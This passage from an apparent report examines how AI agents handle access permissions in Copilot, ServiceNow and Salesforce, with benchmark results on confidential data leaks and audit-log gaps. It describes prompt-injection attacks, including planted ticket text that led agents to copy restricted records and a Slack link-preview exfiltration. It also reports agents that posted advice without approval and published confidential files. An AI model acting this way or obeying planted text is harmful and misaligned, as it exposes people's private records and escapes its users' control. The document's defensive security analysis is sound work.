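Finding the best combination for a large company can take an impractical amount of computing, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, it finds every document that everyone on the list can open, then adds anyone else who can open all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the largest product. Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which fine-tunes models on a customer's data. Copilot Tuning therefore applies the rule for training, but that doesn't show that Copilot applies the intersection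 rule when it searches for documents.

When an assistant combines a fine-tuned model with document search, everyone involved must have permission to use the model and to open each document the search retrieves. If someone works for another company, there may be no fine-tuned model they are allowed to use, and the assistant has to answer them with a general one.

### Large channels, new members and forwarded answers

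The intersection rule can leave an agent with very few documents it can use in a large channel. If each document were open to a random 98% of staff, the agent could use about 36% of the documents in a channel with 50 members and less than 2% in a channel with 200.

Companies usually grant access to whole teams, so real permissions aren't random. In a channel for 200 engineers who share the same project files, the agent might lose access to almost nothing if it could use only documents every member can open. But adding one contractor who can open only the expenses policy would limit the agent to that policy. The agent would be safe but nearly useless, and members might ask for wider permissions to make it work, which would recreate the oversharing the rule is supposed to prevent. It would be better for the agent to answer in the channel from the shared documents and send anything else privately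 to the person who asked, using that person's own access.

New members can also read old answers. Suppose the finance chief and the HR manager discuss the pay budget with the agent before the analyst joins. The rule allows this, because both may open the document. When the analyst joins the channel the next week, she can scroll up and read the agent's answers. To prevent this, the company could hide earlier messages from new members or check each old answer again before showing it. In a channel that any employee may join, the agent could treat the whole company as its readers, but then it could use only documents open to everyone. Bhatt and colleagues require a check on everyone who can read a shared document when the assistant works on it, but that check doesn't cover people who gain access later.

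Permissions on the source documents change too. If the HR manager moves to another department and loses access to the pay budget, an agent that searches for documents can apply the change in its next answer. A model trained on the pay budget still contains what it learned, so the company has to remove the manager's access to the model. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to future work.

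Anyone who reads an answer can forward it, and no check made when the question is asked can prevent that. People could always forward documents too, but an answer copied as plain text doesn't carry the source file's permissions, so a recipient who couldn't open the pay budget can still read a figure from it.

Some readers may not be on the membership list. Kolhe describes a flaw that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in 2025 in Anthropic's software for connecting agents to Slack, a workplace chat service. Planted instructions could make an agent read sensitive files and put their contents into a web address in a Slack message. Slack would then visit the address to preview the link, which sent the contents to the attacker's server. Anthropic withdrew the software without repairing it. The intersection rule would have limited the theft to documents that every member could open,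 but it would not have counted the attacker as a reader.

Kolhe acknowledges that the rule can't make up for wrong permissions, as do Bhatt and colleagues. If someone has shared the layoff plan with the whole company, an agent that follows the rule could still quote it to a channel that includes Brenda.

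## ServiceNow: limiting an agent to part of a user's roles

An agent that has all of an HR manager's access can usually open every HR case, even when the manager asks about only one. ServiceNow administrators can reduce that access with role masking, which limits an agent to a chosen subset of the asking user's roles. In ServiceNow, a role is a named set of permissions, such as "HR case reader", rather than a place in a hierarchy as in Salesforce. Masking checks one user's roles against a list that an administrator has approved, unlike the rule for group chats, which compares the permissions of several readers.

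### Starting an agent and reading records

ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* (2026) describes a two-part setup. The administrator first chooses who can use the agent: people with particular roles, anyone who has signed in, or the public. ServiceNow turns this choice into an access control list. The administrator then chooses what data the agent can reach.

The first setting is easy to mistake for the second. ServiceNow says these lists don't define an agent's actions and calls the belief that they do "a common source of confusion." The name probably contributes to the confusion, because ServiceNow also uses access control lists to determine who can read records. If a company lets only HR staff use an agent, for example, the list doesn't stop the agent from reading a misconduct investigation when an HR officer asks about holiday pay.

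An agent without an access control list used to be open to everyone. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026), new customer systems now block access to any agent without its own list. Customers who upgrade an older system have to turn on this protection themselves.

The records an agent can read depend on its user identity. By default, the agent runs as a "dynamic user" and takes on the roles of whoever calls it. It can instead run as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles, much like the agent user in Salesforce. ServiceNow offers this option for tasks that need records the caller can't open.

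Masking applies only to dynamic users. ServiceNow reasons that an administrator has already chosen an AI user's roles and can keep them to a minimum. If the administrator assigns too many, the masking settings won't limit them.

Administrators must now set a mask for every agent that runs as a dynamic user. They can override this requirement by ticking "allow all roles", but ServiceNow advises against it. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) also tells administrators to check that the system property that turns masking on exists. The property is true by default, but if it is missing, the system uses a fallback value of false. Masking is then off, and an agent inherits all of its caller's roles.

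### An HR manager's five roles

Petra is an invented HR manager. The example follows five of her roles, with short names for each.

| Short name | Role | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| cases | HR case reader | HR cases, such as payroll and benefits questions |
| profiles | HR profile reader | Employees' HR profiles |
| secure | HR secure information reader | Sensitive personal information, as well as cases and profiles |
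| articles | HR knowledge writer | HR help articles, including the right to edit them |
| relations | Employee relations case reader | Misconduct investigations |

The first four roles come with the HR manager role, according to ServiceNow's *Components installed with Case and Knowledge Management* (2026). An administrator gave Petra the fifth separately. Employee relations cases can include allegations, interviews and evidence. Kohei, a ServiceNow user who tried the software, found in *Employee Relations Application Setup* (2023) that ordinary HR staff couldn't open these cases without the fifth role.

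A ServiceNow workflow calls one or more agents, and each agent calls tools. Some tools are skills, which run a prepared prompt. Petra's workflow prepares for new employees' first day. Its agent looks up their open HR cases, and a skill uses their profiles to write short introductions for their teams.

The administrator has approved these roles:

```
Petra's roles    R  = {cases, profiles, secure, articles, relations}
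Workflow's mask  Mw = {cases, profiles, articles}
Agent's mask     Ma = {cases, profiles, contracts}
Skill's mask     Ms = {profiles}
```

When Petra starts the workflow, ServiceNow goes through six steps.

| Step | What ServiceNow does | Result for Petra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the workflow's access list against the user's roles | The list requires "cases", so she can start the workflow |
| 2 | Applies the workflow's mask | "Cases", "profiles" and "articles" remain |
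| 3 | Checks the agent's access list against the remaining roles | The list requires "cases", so the workflow can call the agent |
| 4 | Applies the agent's mask | "Cases" and "profiles" remain |
| 5 | Checks the tool's access list against the agent's roles | The list requires "profiles", so the agent can call the skill |
| 6 | Applies the tool's mask, if the tool is a skill | "Profiles" remains |

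The effective roles at each level are the intersection of Petra's roles with every mask so far:

```
Workflow  R ∩ Mw            = {cases, profiles, articles}
Agent     R ∩ Mw ∩ Ma       = {cases, profiles}
Skill     R ∩ Mw ∩ Ma ∩ Ms  = {profiles}
```

The agent's mask also approves "contracts", an invented role that Petra doesn't have. This has no effect because a mask can only remove roles, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026).

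The order of the steps can cause puzzling failures. If the skill's access list required "secure", Petra would fail at step 5 even though she has that role, because the workflow's mask removed it at step 2. ServiceNow says the whole run then fails, even when the request doesn't need the skill. Administrators can see which list or mask caused the failure. The right fix is usually a small change to one of them, but an administrator in a hurry may tick "allow all roles" instead.

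Masks are also fairly coarse, because they work on roles and not on individual records. Petra's agent needs "cases" to find a new employee's payroll question, and that role lets it read everyone else's payroll questions too. An administrator who approved "secure" but left out "cases" would not block access to the cases, since "secure" also grants it. The skill's mask also doesn't control what text the agent sends to the skill, so if that text includes a payroll problem, the skill could include it in the introduction.

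### The same workflow with an AI user

Team leaders outside HR now want to request introductions themselves. They have no HR roles, so the workflow fails for them. The administrator creates an AI user with the same five roles as Petra, sets the workflow to run as that user and opens the workflow's access list to any signed-in user. A sample in ServiceNow's developer guide *AiAgent* also combines a fixed identity with an access list open to all signed-in users.

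Leo, who leads a marketing team, starts the workflow. ServiceNow checks his own roles only at step 1, then checks the AI user's roles from then on. The workflow's mask no longer applies, but the agent still runs as a dynamic user, and the agent's own mask leaves it with the "cases" and "profiles" roles. Leo can now ask about any colleague's payroll case.

If the administrator runs the agent as the AI user too, the agent's mask stops applying and it gets all five roles. The skill keeps its own mask, so it still has only the "profiles" role. But the agent's ordinary record search isn't a skill, so it can't have a mask and can open misconduct investigation records for Leo.

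| A colleague's record | Petra, all masks on | Leo, all masks on | Leo, workflow runs as AI user | Leo, workflow and agent run as AI user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll case | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits case | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive personal information | No | No | No | Yes |
| Misconduct investigation | No | No | No | Yes |

ServiceNow says that tools "always run as dynamic users," and a dynamic user is whoever or whatever makes the call. In this case the agent calls the tool, so the record search uses the agent's roles. Administrators may be falsely reassured if they take the statement to mean that the search returns to Leo's own access.

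The administrator could have given the AI user only the "profiles" role and removed the case lookup from the team leaders' version. Leo would still get his introductions, but the agent couldn't open any HR cases.

### A restricted ticket copied to the wrong user

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for business systems, published a test in which planted text steered an agent that had broad access. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, used an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's, and planted the text in one of that account's tickets. When an administrator later used an agent on that ticket, the agent, with help from a second agent, copied the contents of a restricted ticket into it, where Costello's account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

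In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records outside the company.

The permission checks on the tickets worked as designed. They kept the low-level account out of the restricted ticket, and they let the agent in because it was running as the administrator. ServiceNow's *Base system roles* (2025) explains that the administrator role passes all role checks and can override access control lists. This is another confused deputy problem, but while Tymshare's user had to run the compiler, Costello's low-level account only had to leave a ticket for another user's agent to read.

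*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's task requires. This case fits that definition because the administrator had permission to read one ticket and edit the other, but hadn't asked for either. Ordinary permissions describe what a user may do, without recording which of those actions the user wants done today.

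ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. By default, agents published to the same channel belong to one team and can call on one another, so The Hacker News described the attack as exploiting default configurations. But the defaults alone may not have been enough, because AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when tools run without human approval, which is set for each tool.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. SecurityBrief US reported that the company launched AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, at the same time, and AppOmni's article repeatedly recommends it. ServiceNow's reply makes the test itself credible, but there is much less support for Costello's wider claim that companies are "likely already at risk" if they haven't examined their settings closely. MIT's AI Agent Index classes the work as risk research, not an incident, and found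 no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents that might show how often such an attack works.

### Controls that would have narrowed the result

Role masking would have helped more in some of Costello's tests than in others. A mask that left out the administrator role should have stopped the agents from making anyone an administrator, and one that left out HR roles would have kept them out of HR cases. Masking might not have protected the restricted ticket, because an agent that handles support tickets needs a role that opens them, and that role may well open the restricted one too.

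Masks also take work to maintain. ServiceNow warns that an overly strict mask can block access the agent is supposed to have. According to ServiceNow's *Configuring user access and data permissions for agentic workflows* (2025), the agents that come with its applications have predefined roles, which customers must include in the data settings. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026) explains that when several departments share an agent, each can add its own roles to the mask. But every addition makes the mask less restrictive for anyone who has roles in more than one department.

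Putting agents in separate teams would have kept an agent that only summarises tickets from calling one that edits them. AppOmni recommends this but acknowledges that a misled agent could still do whatever its own team can do. A company that does this loses some of the convenience of letting agents find help by themselves, and has to design a workflow wherever two teams need to work together.

Human approval would have given the administrator a chance to stop the copying. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode, and administrators set it for each tool. Unlike the revenue figure that Bob disguised as a meeting date, text from a restricted ticket should look wrong to an attentive reader when it appears in someone else's ticket. But a person has to check every action, and someone who approves dozens of routine updates a day may stop reading them. Another property makes workflows run fully autonomously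 even if their tools are supervised. It is off by default, according to ServiceNow (2025), and administrators should leave it off.

A simpler precaution is to separate the system administrator and HR administrator roles. ServiceNow's *Manage HR roles* (2026) says the first includes the second by default, and tells customers to split them after setup. Otherwise, an attacker who plants text in an IT ticket could reach HR records through any unmasked agent that a system administrator uses. The change takes little work, although the company has to assign its scheduled HR jobs to another account.

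None of these controls tracks where information goes. In the AppOmni test, reading the restricted ticket and editing the other one were both permitted, and the harm came from doing them in sequence. Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a system that labels each agent, tool and database and records how information moves between them. If the path breaks a written rule, SEAgent can block the action or ask the user. A company could, for example, forbid moving text from restricted tickets into tickets that outsiders can read.

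No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the benchmarks Ji and colleagues used, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, reduced task success by up to 34%. The benchmarks didn't involve ServiceNow, though, and someone still has to write the labels and rules.

### Changes since the finding

ServiceNow first responded by clarifying its documentation. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, the company introduced role masking in December 2025 and made it a required part of the setup. Chen doesn't connect this change to AppOmni's work. ServiceNow had already added access lists for agents and the choice between dynamic and AI users. Chen recommends that customers review access to agents they built earlier.

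In 2026, ServiceNow introduced the rule that denies access to agents without a list. It wouldn't have prevented the copying, because the person who started the agent was an administrator who was allowed to do so. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026) list no change to the automatic grouping of agents, so customers who want separate teams should check the grouping and set it up themselves.

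## How well AI models judge who may see a record

Role masking and the other controls described earlier keep records away from the agent. If an administrator makes them too permissive, the record reaches the language model, and only the model's judgement can keep it out of the answer. Marek's agent, for example, found Dana's final warning through a badly written sharing rule. A tactful colleague who found the warning would probably have told Marek only that Dana couldn't cover his accounts. Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments to test whether models also withhold such details.

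### Database questions with written rules

In the simplest experiments, the model gets the access rules in writing. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) defined four roles for each of the 233 databases in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third every table but only some columns, and the fourth a few harmless tables and summary figures. If a role could open the table of students but not its email column, the model was supposed to refuse a question about students' email addresses. A program worked out the right response for each role and question.

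The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model read the question and the rules, then either wrote a database query or refused. In the second, a model wrote the query without seeing the rules, then a model checked the query against them in a separate step. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on permitted and forbidden questions from Spider.

The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. "Forbidden refused" is the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. "Refusals correct" is the share of its refusals that went to someone who lacked permission.

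| Design | Spider: forbidden refused | Spider: refusals correct | BIRD: forbidden refused | BIRD: refusals correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 71% | 91% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a separate check | 86% | 89% | 95% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B alone | 56% | 64% | 61% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 91% | 87% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 93% | 94% | 81% | 56% |

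GPT-4o-mini alone let through 29 of every 100 forbidden questions on Spider, and the separate check cut this to 14. The fine-tuned model let through 7, but it did worse on BIRD, which it hadn't trained on. Nearly half of its refusals there went to people who were entitled to an answer. A company that fine-tuned a model on one department's rules might have the same trouble when it used the model in another department.

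The separate check's accuracy depended on the model doing it. When Mistral 7B checked its own queries on Spider, about half of its refusals were wrong. The check also didn't help in every case, although Klisura and colleagues describe it as consistently better. When the prompt included a few worked examples, adding the check lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two percentages in the table) from 0.832 to 0.775 on Spider and from 0.780 to 0.720 on BIRD.

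Longer rules made all three designs less reliable. The short rule sets in BIRD averaged about 2,700 characters and the long ones about 22,700. GPT-4o-mini working alone, with examples in its prompt, refused 92% of forbidden questions under the short rules and 69% under the long ones. Klisura and colleagues report that the version with a check let through 5.5% of forbidden questions under the short rules and 33% under the long ones. But they also report that the checker refused 97% of forbidden questions under the long rules, which is hard to reconcile with the 33%. If the 97% figure is right, long rules mainly made the checker refuse people who had permission.

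Smaller models such as Mistral 7B sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. In another example, a user could see employees' names and departments but not their salaries. A model working alone wrote a query for average salaries, which a separate check caught.

The rules in these tests are ordinary database permission commands, so a real database would reject that query every time if the agent ran it under the user's own login. The experiment therefore measures how well models do a job that existing software already does better. The results are still useful, because a model that misreads exact rules is unlikely to do well with vague ones.

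All the models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But better general ability may not be enough to make a model follow access rules well. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a model with high scores on ordinary database questions might still break access rules often, or refuse questions it could answer from permitted data.

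### Organisational roles

Many company rules aren't written as database commands. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, describes an employee's role and permissions in words, and the model must grant a request in full, grant part of it or reject it. The harder questions involve three or five permissions at once. According to Klisura and colleagues, even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several rules interacted.

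They also ran OrgAccess themselves with GPT-4o-mini. On the hardest questions, the model's average F1 across the three possible answers was 0.195, or 0.253 with a checking step. Without that step, its score for full grants was zero on both the medium and the hard questions, which means it didn't correctly identify any request that deserved full access. It mostly rejected requests, which protects records, but employees who keep getting refused will look for another way to get the information.

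Training on roles has had mixed results too. For *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues invented two organisations with 20 roles each and trained six small models to answer or refuse according to the role of the person asking. On a set of adapted everyday instructions, the trained models still answered between 24% and 34% of the requests they should have refused. The researchers had assigned those instructions to roles by grouping similar texts, so some boundaries were probably arbitrary, and a person might also have guessed wrong.

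### Confidentiality without a written rule

An agent that deals with customers often has no rule for the exact question it receives, so it has to recognise confidential information itself. Researchers at Salesforce tested this in *CRMArena-Pro* (2025). They filled a Salesforce system with invented data and gave agents 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and pricing. They also asked for information that the agents should have withheld, such as other customers' details and internal company data.

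The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless the researchers told them to protect it. Adding that instruction to the prompt made them refuse more often, but it also often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. Their performance was already low, with the leading agents completing about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35% of those that took several. Salesforce sells agents for this work, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. However, the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe Agentforce today.

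Two experiments from 2026 tested newer models. They used different tasks, so their scores can't be compared question by question with the older ones, but they are better evidence about the models a company might buy now.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. An employee asked one agent a question, gave a harmless reason and didn't try to trick anyone. The agent passed the question to a specialist agent with access to restricted HR, finance or security records. This resembles the ServiceNow workflow in which Leo's request reached an agent with more access than Leo had.

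Restricted information reached an employee who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist agent could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did. It disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the first agent passed it on all but three of those times. Four of the ten models failed in all nine of their runs, GPT-5.6 Terra failed in six, and the most careful model failed in one.

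In the HR runs, colleagues' pay never reached the employee, but their performance ratings did in 21 of 30 runs, and so did information about who was on a performance plan or a watch list. The models may treat pay as obviously private and performance records as ordinary work information. The questions may also have given them less reason to mention pay.

In the other experiment, the agent's user was entitled to read everything, but the agent had to judge what to tell other people. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on the essential information and withhold sensitive material that turned up in the same search. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. LeadDev describes one example, in which an agent negotiated the renewal of a software contract. The agent appropriately gave the supplier details of current usage and comparisons with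 competitors, but it also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics and budget.

Fu and colleagues found that agents that completed more of the task often committed more violations. Similarly, CRMArena-Pro found that instructions to protect information made agents less useful. Both results make sense if a model includes anything relevant to the task. But the supplier shouldn't have seen the budget precisely because it was highly relevant to the negotiation.

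### Cyberhaven's publishing test

Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a test of five models by researchers at Cyberhaven, a data-security company that has launched a product for controlling how agents use data (Cyberhaven, 2026). Each agent had to prepare and publish a marketing report on six months of product performance. It could read internal documents with relevant figures, including confidential board papers and customer data. Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs.

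The models were newer than those in the other experiments. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1. The three models with downloadable weights had 57 disclosures in 60 runs, and in 16 of those runs the agent made entire confidential files public. That leaves 30 disclosures in 40 runs for the two closed models. Their 75% rate is lower, but still too high to trust them with both confidential documents and the ability to publish.

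The two news accounts differ on what the agents were told. 商傳媒 says the prompt explicitly required confidentiality, while Business Quarter says only that the sensitive documents were identified as confidential. The agents therefore either disobeyed an instruction or failed to conclude from a label that they shouldn't publish the documents. In either case, they often recognised during the task that the material was confidential and published it anyway, so a failure to recognise confidential material doesn't fully explain the disclosures.

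The researchers also looked at whether asking a person for approval would help. They programmed a simulated user to tell the agent to use its own judgement whenever it asked for authorisation. This user was about as unhelpful as possible, but most disclosures didn't depend on the user's answer. In 69 of the 87 cases, the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user, and in 54 the information was public before the user first replied. In the remaining 18 cases, the agent mentioned the material and went ahead. A more careful user might have stopped those 18. Stopping the other 69 would have required the system to hold back publication and the user to spot the problem without the agent's help.

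Software classified the results, and people reviewed 29 runs. The reviewers found that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's classification in 26. Because every reviewed run contained a disclosure, the review doesn't show how reliably the software recognised runs without one.

The 87% figure comes from one task at one invented company, and Cyberhaven benefits from a high number. The task was also hard, because the agent was about to publish a report and had been shown confidential figures on the same subject. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* covers a wider range of work, including handling refunds, analysing sales data and publishing content. A company would need to test a similar range of tasks with its own documents to estimate how often its agents might leak data.

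Similar disclosures have happened in real companies. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations had appeared openly on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots of their changes for review. The developers were entitled to see all of these images, but many agents put them where anyone could see them. Glow also sells security software, though its figure is a count of published images and not a rate from a designed test.

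### Fixed checks and the model's judgement

These results are relevant to a disagreement about where to enforce confidentiality. Some argue that fixed checks outside the model must decide who may see a record. Others argue that permissions are too coarse for this and that the model must also judge the context.

The argument for fixed permission checks is that they give the same answer however someone phrases the question, and that a model can't disclose a record it never received. Bhatt and colleagues, who proposed checking the access of everyone who reads an answer, take this view. Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for it. They changed their system to pass the employee's permissions to the specialist agent along with the request. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee, and the agents still responded to the task every time. Those runs used a single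 model, and 20 runs can't rule out an occasional failure. But the change didn't require a better model, and the original system had failed with all ten models tested.

The argument for judgement is that permissions control who can open a record, but not what that person may pass on. Suppose a team leader asks Petra, the HR manager, when a colleague will be back at work. Petra may open the colleague's medical note and share the return date, but not the diagnosis. A setting that lets her read the note can't make this distinction, and blocking the note would stop her from answering a legitimate question. Lahjouji and Colaco use the term contextual integrity for the idea that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the sender, the recipient and the norms of the situation, as well as on whether the information is secret.

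Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar also argue against relying on simple filters in *ACCESS DENIED INC*. They say that filtering by clearance level can hurt performance and create its own privacy problems, so models should understand the access rules. The software negotiation is another good example, since the agent would have negotiated less well if the budget had been hidden from it.

The experiments support this side's description of the problem but not its solution. CI-Work and Cyberhaven's test show that agents can do damage with information they were properly allowed to read, which a check on reading can't prevent. But the models' own judgement often fails in these same cases, and none of the experiments found a model that could be left to make the decision alone.

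Fixed checks are much better than a model's judgement for controlling who can read a record. If a rule can be written down exactly, as in the database tests, a company gains nothing by asking a model to enforce it. Judgement matters for the decisions that remain after those checks, such as which part of Petra's answer may go to the team leader. Klisura and colleagues also favour combining the two and recommend keeping external checks where sensitive data is involved.

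Fixed checks can restrict publishing as well as reading. The agents in Cyberhaven's test could both read board papers and publish outside the company, though few jobs require one agent to do both. If the system had let them save drafts but not publish them, the 87 disclosures would have stayed private until someone else published them. That person would still have had to read each draft carefully, because a sales figure from a board paper looks much like any other.

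Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can add only one advanced protection. Like SEAgent, it uses labels to track information as it moves. A report that drew on the board papers would carry their label, and the system could refuse to publish it. But language models mix their material thoroughly, so after an agent has read one confidential page, a cautious system may have to treat everything the agent writes as confidential, including the harmless parts. Someone then has to judge what to release, though for fewer documents and with a person better placed to decide.

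### The Meta incident

An AI agent can also expose records by giving bad advice to the people who control access. This happened at Meta in March 2026, according to an internal incident report described by the technology publication The Information. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta reportedly gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

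Meta confirmed the incident. A spokesperson told The Verge that no user data had been mishandled, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee had known the answer came from a bot. The length of the exposure, the kinds of data and the severity rating come from press accounts of the internal report. Meta's statement that no user data was mishandled leaves open whether unauthorised engineers opened any.

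The agent posted without permission, but a person made the change that exposed the data, so it is a little unfair that some headlines called the agent "rogue". None of the controls on an agent's own access would have prevented the exposure, because the agent didn't need to open the data or alter any setting. It might have been prevented if a second engineer had reviewed the change, or if someone had tried the change in a test system and then attempted to open the data from an account that shouldn't have access.

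The forum probably made the mistake easier to make. An answer posted below a question looks like a colleague's, even with a notice that a bot wrote it. The engineer who had used the agent hadn't yet approved the answer, but the employee may reasonably have assumed that somebody had.

### Salesforce's assistant for sharing settings

Salesforce offers administrators an assistant, Setup with Agentforce, that explains sharing settings and can change them. Its job is narrower than that of Meta's agent, and it works inside the system it advises on. An administrator at the invented company could ask it why Marek can see Dana's warning and expect an answer about the company's own rules, whereas a general chatbot could only describe how Salesforce usually works. This could save much of the work of tracing by hand who can read the note.

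There seems to be no public measurement of how often the assistant's explanations are right or its changes do what the administrator wanted. The experiments on access rules give some reason for caution, because models did worse as the rules got longer, and a Salesforce object can have hundreds of sharing rules. But the model may not have to work out the rules itself. The assistant could get a user's access from Salesforce's ordinary permission checks and use the model only to put the result into words.

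A company can test an assistant's explanations on records whose readers it already knows. After the planners received "View All", 153 people could see Dana's warning. An assistant that overlooked the permissions that override sharing would count only 111, leaving out the 40 planners and the two administrators. The administrator could ask the assistant who can see each of a few dozen records, including some with nested groups and inherited access, and compare its answers with what test users can open.

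An assistant's changes to sharing rules need a stricter test than its explanations, because a wrong rule affects everyone it covers without anyone having to act on it. The administrator should first test the change in a copy of the system, using Marek's account. Approving the assistant's proposal on screen is a weaker safeguard. At Meta, a person read the agent's advice before acting on it, and the data was still exposed.

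## What the audit log shows and omits

After its agent's bad advice left internal data open for about two hours, Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. A company needs an audit log, the system's record of who opened or changed what and when, to support such a statement. These logs work best when people open records themselves. When an agent reads a record for someone and repeats part of it, the log may not list that person as having opened anything.

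### What the investigator has to establish

Suppose Dana tells HR that the sales team knows about her final warning. The investigator has to find out:

- who asked the question
- which agent answered, and whose identity it used
- which records it read
- what text it showed
- who saw that text
- which permission let the agent read the records

Each time an account reads a record, an ordinary access log adds a line with the account, the record and the time. The log's usefulness depends on which identity the agent used.

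| Question | Agent runs as the user | Agent has its own account | Agent uses its builder's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Yes | No | No, the builder appears instead |
| Which agent answered? | No, the user seems to have opened the record | Yes, if no other agent shares the account | No |
| Which records did it read? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What text did it show, and to whom? | No | No | No |
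| Which permission allowed it? | No | No | No |

When Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft's audit log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for opening a file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. This is more accurate than recording that the person opened the file, but an investigator who searches only for people who opened the warning won't find Marek, because Copilot read it for him.

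If the agent has its own account, every line of its activity in the audit log shows that account's name, regardless of who made the request. To identify the user, an investigator has to find the conversation in another log and match the times, which gets difficult when several people use the agent in the same minute.

Using the builder's login is worse because the log then identifies the wrong person. At the invented company, an administrator shared an agent that uses the administrator's own login to search Salesforce. If Marek asks the agent about Dana, Salesforce's access log would show that the administrator read her warning. An investigator who had only that log might accuse the administrator of snooping.

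None of these logs records why the system allowed the read. In Salesforce, Marek's access could have come from a sharing rule, a nested group or a "View All" permission, and the investigator has to work out which from the settings. If an administrator has already corrected the sharing rule, the current settings no longer show how Marek got in. So it's worth saving a copy of the settings before repairing them, although the repair shouldn't wait long.

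*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a paper by two Google engineers, proposes a fuller record of each step an agent takes. It would include the part of the system that acted, the person responsible and the approval in force at the time, and the agent could not alter it. The paper cites a study of existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Those were research logs, and Microsoft's and Salesforce's logs do include times. The proposal would help most with agents that use someone else's login, because it lists the responsible person separately from the part of the system that read the data.

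### Why permitted access raises no alarm

Security software typically looks for failed logins, refused requests and unusually large downloads. When Marek's agent reads Dana's warning, the login is valid, the request succeeds and the agent reads only a few records. The sharing rule allows Marek to see the warning, so the read doesn't look suspicious. Only someone who knows that the rule is wrong would notice a problem.

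Even unauthorised access can go unnoticed. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to the agency, none of those organisations detected the access before the AI companies reported it (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that the agency blamed exposed credentials, public code and overly permissive cloud roles.

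A company can search the audit log for some reads that were permitted but shouldn't have happened. Microsoft's Copilot entries include the sensitivity label of each file, so an administrator could search for files with an HR label that Copilot read for people outside HR. This would find Marek's case if somebody had labelled the warning. It would also return some legitimate reads, such as a manager asking about a member of their own team.

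An agent's summary also lets people learn what a record says without opening it. Marek reads about the warning in one sentence in a chat window. If he pastes that sentence into a message to Ines, she learns about the warning too, though neither of them has opened the file. The access log has at most one entry for the agent's read of the record, however many people learn what it says.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

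Even the log entry recording that an agent had read a file was sometimes missing or incomplete in 2025. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the read appearing in the audit log. He reported the fault to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August.

Korman found the fault by accident while testing a product that uses the logs, so ordinary employees may have caused gaps without knowing it. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury of Zenity described the fault at a security conference in August 2024, before Korman's report and a year before the fix.

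On 14 August 2025, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, first because customers didn't have to install anything and then because the fault wasn't "critical". The first reason is weak because customers still needed to know that an empty log didn't prove that nobody had used Copilot to read a file. That could matter in a dismissal case, or to a company deciding whether it had to notify anyone of an exposure.

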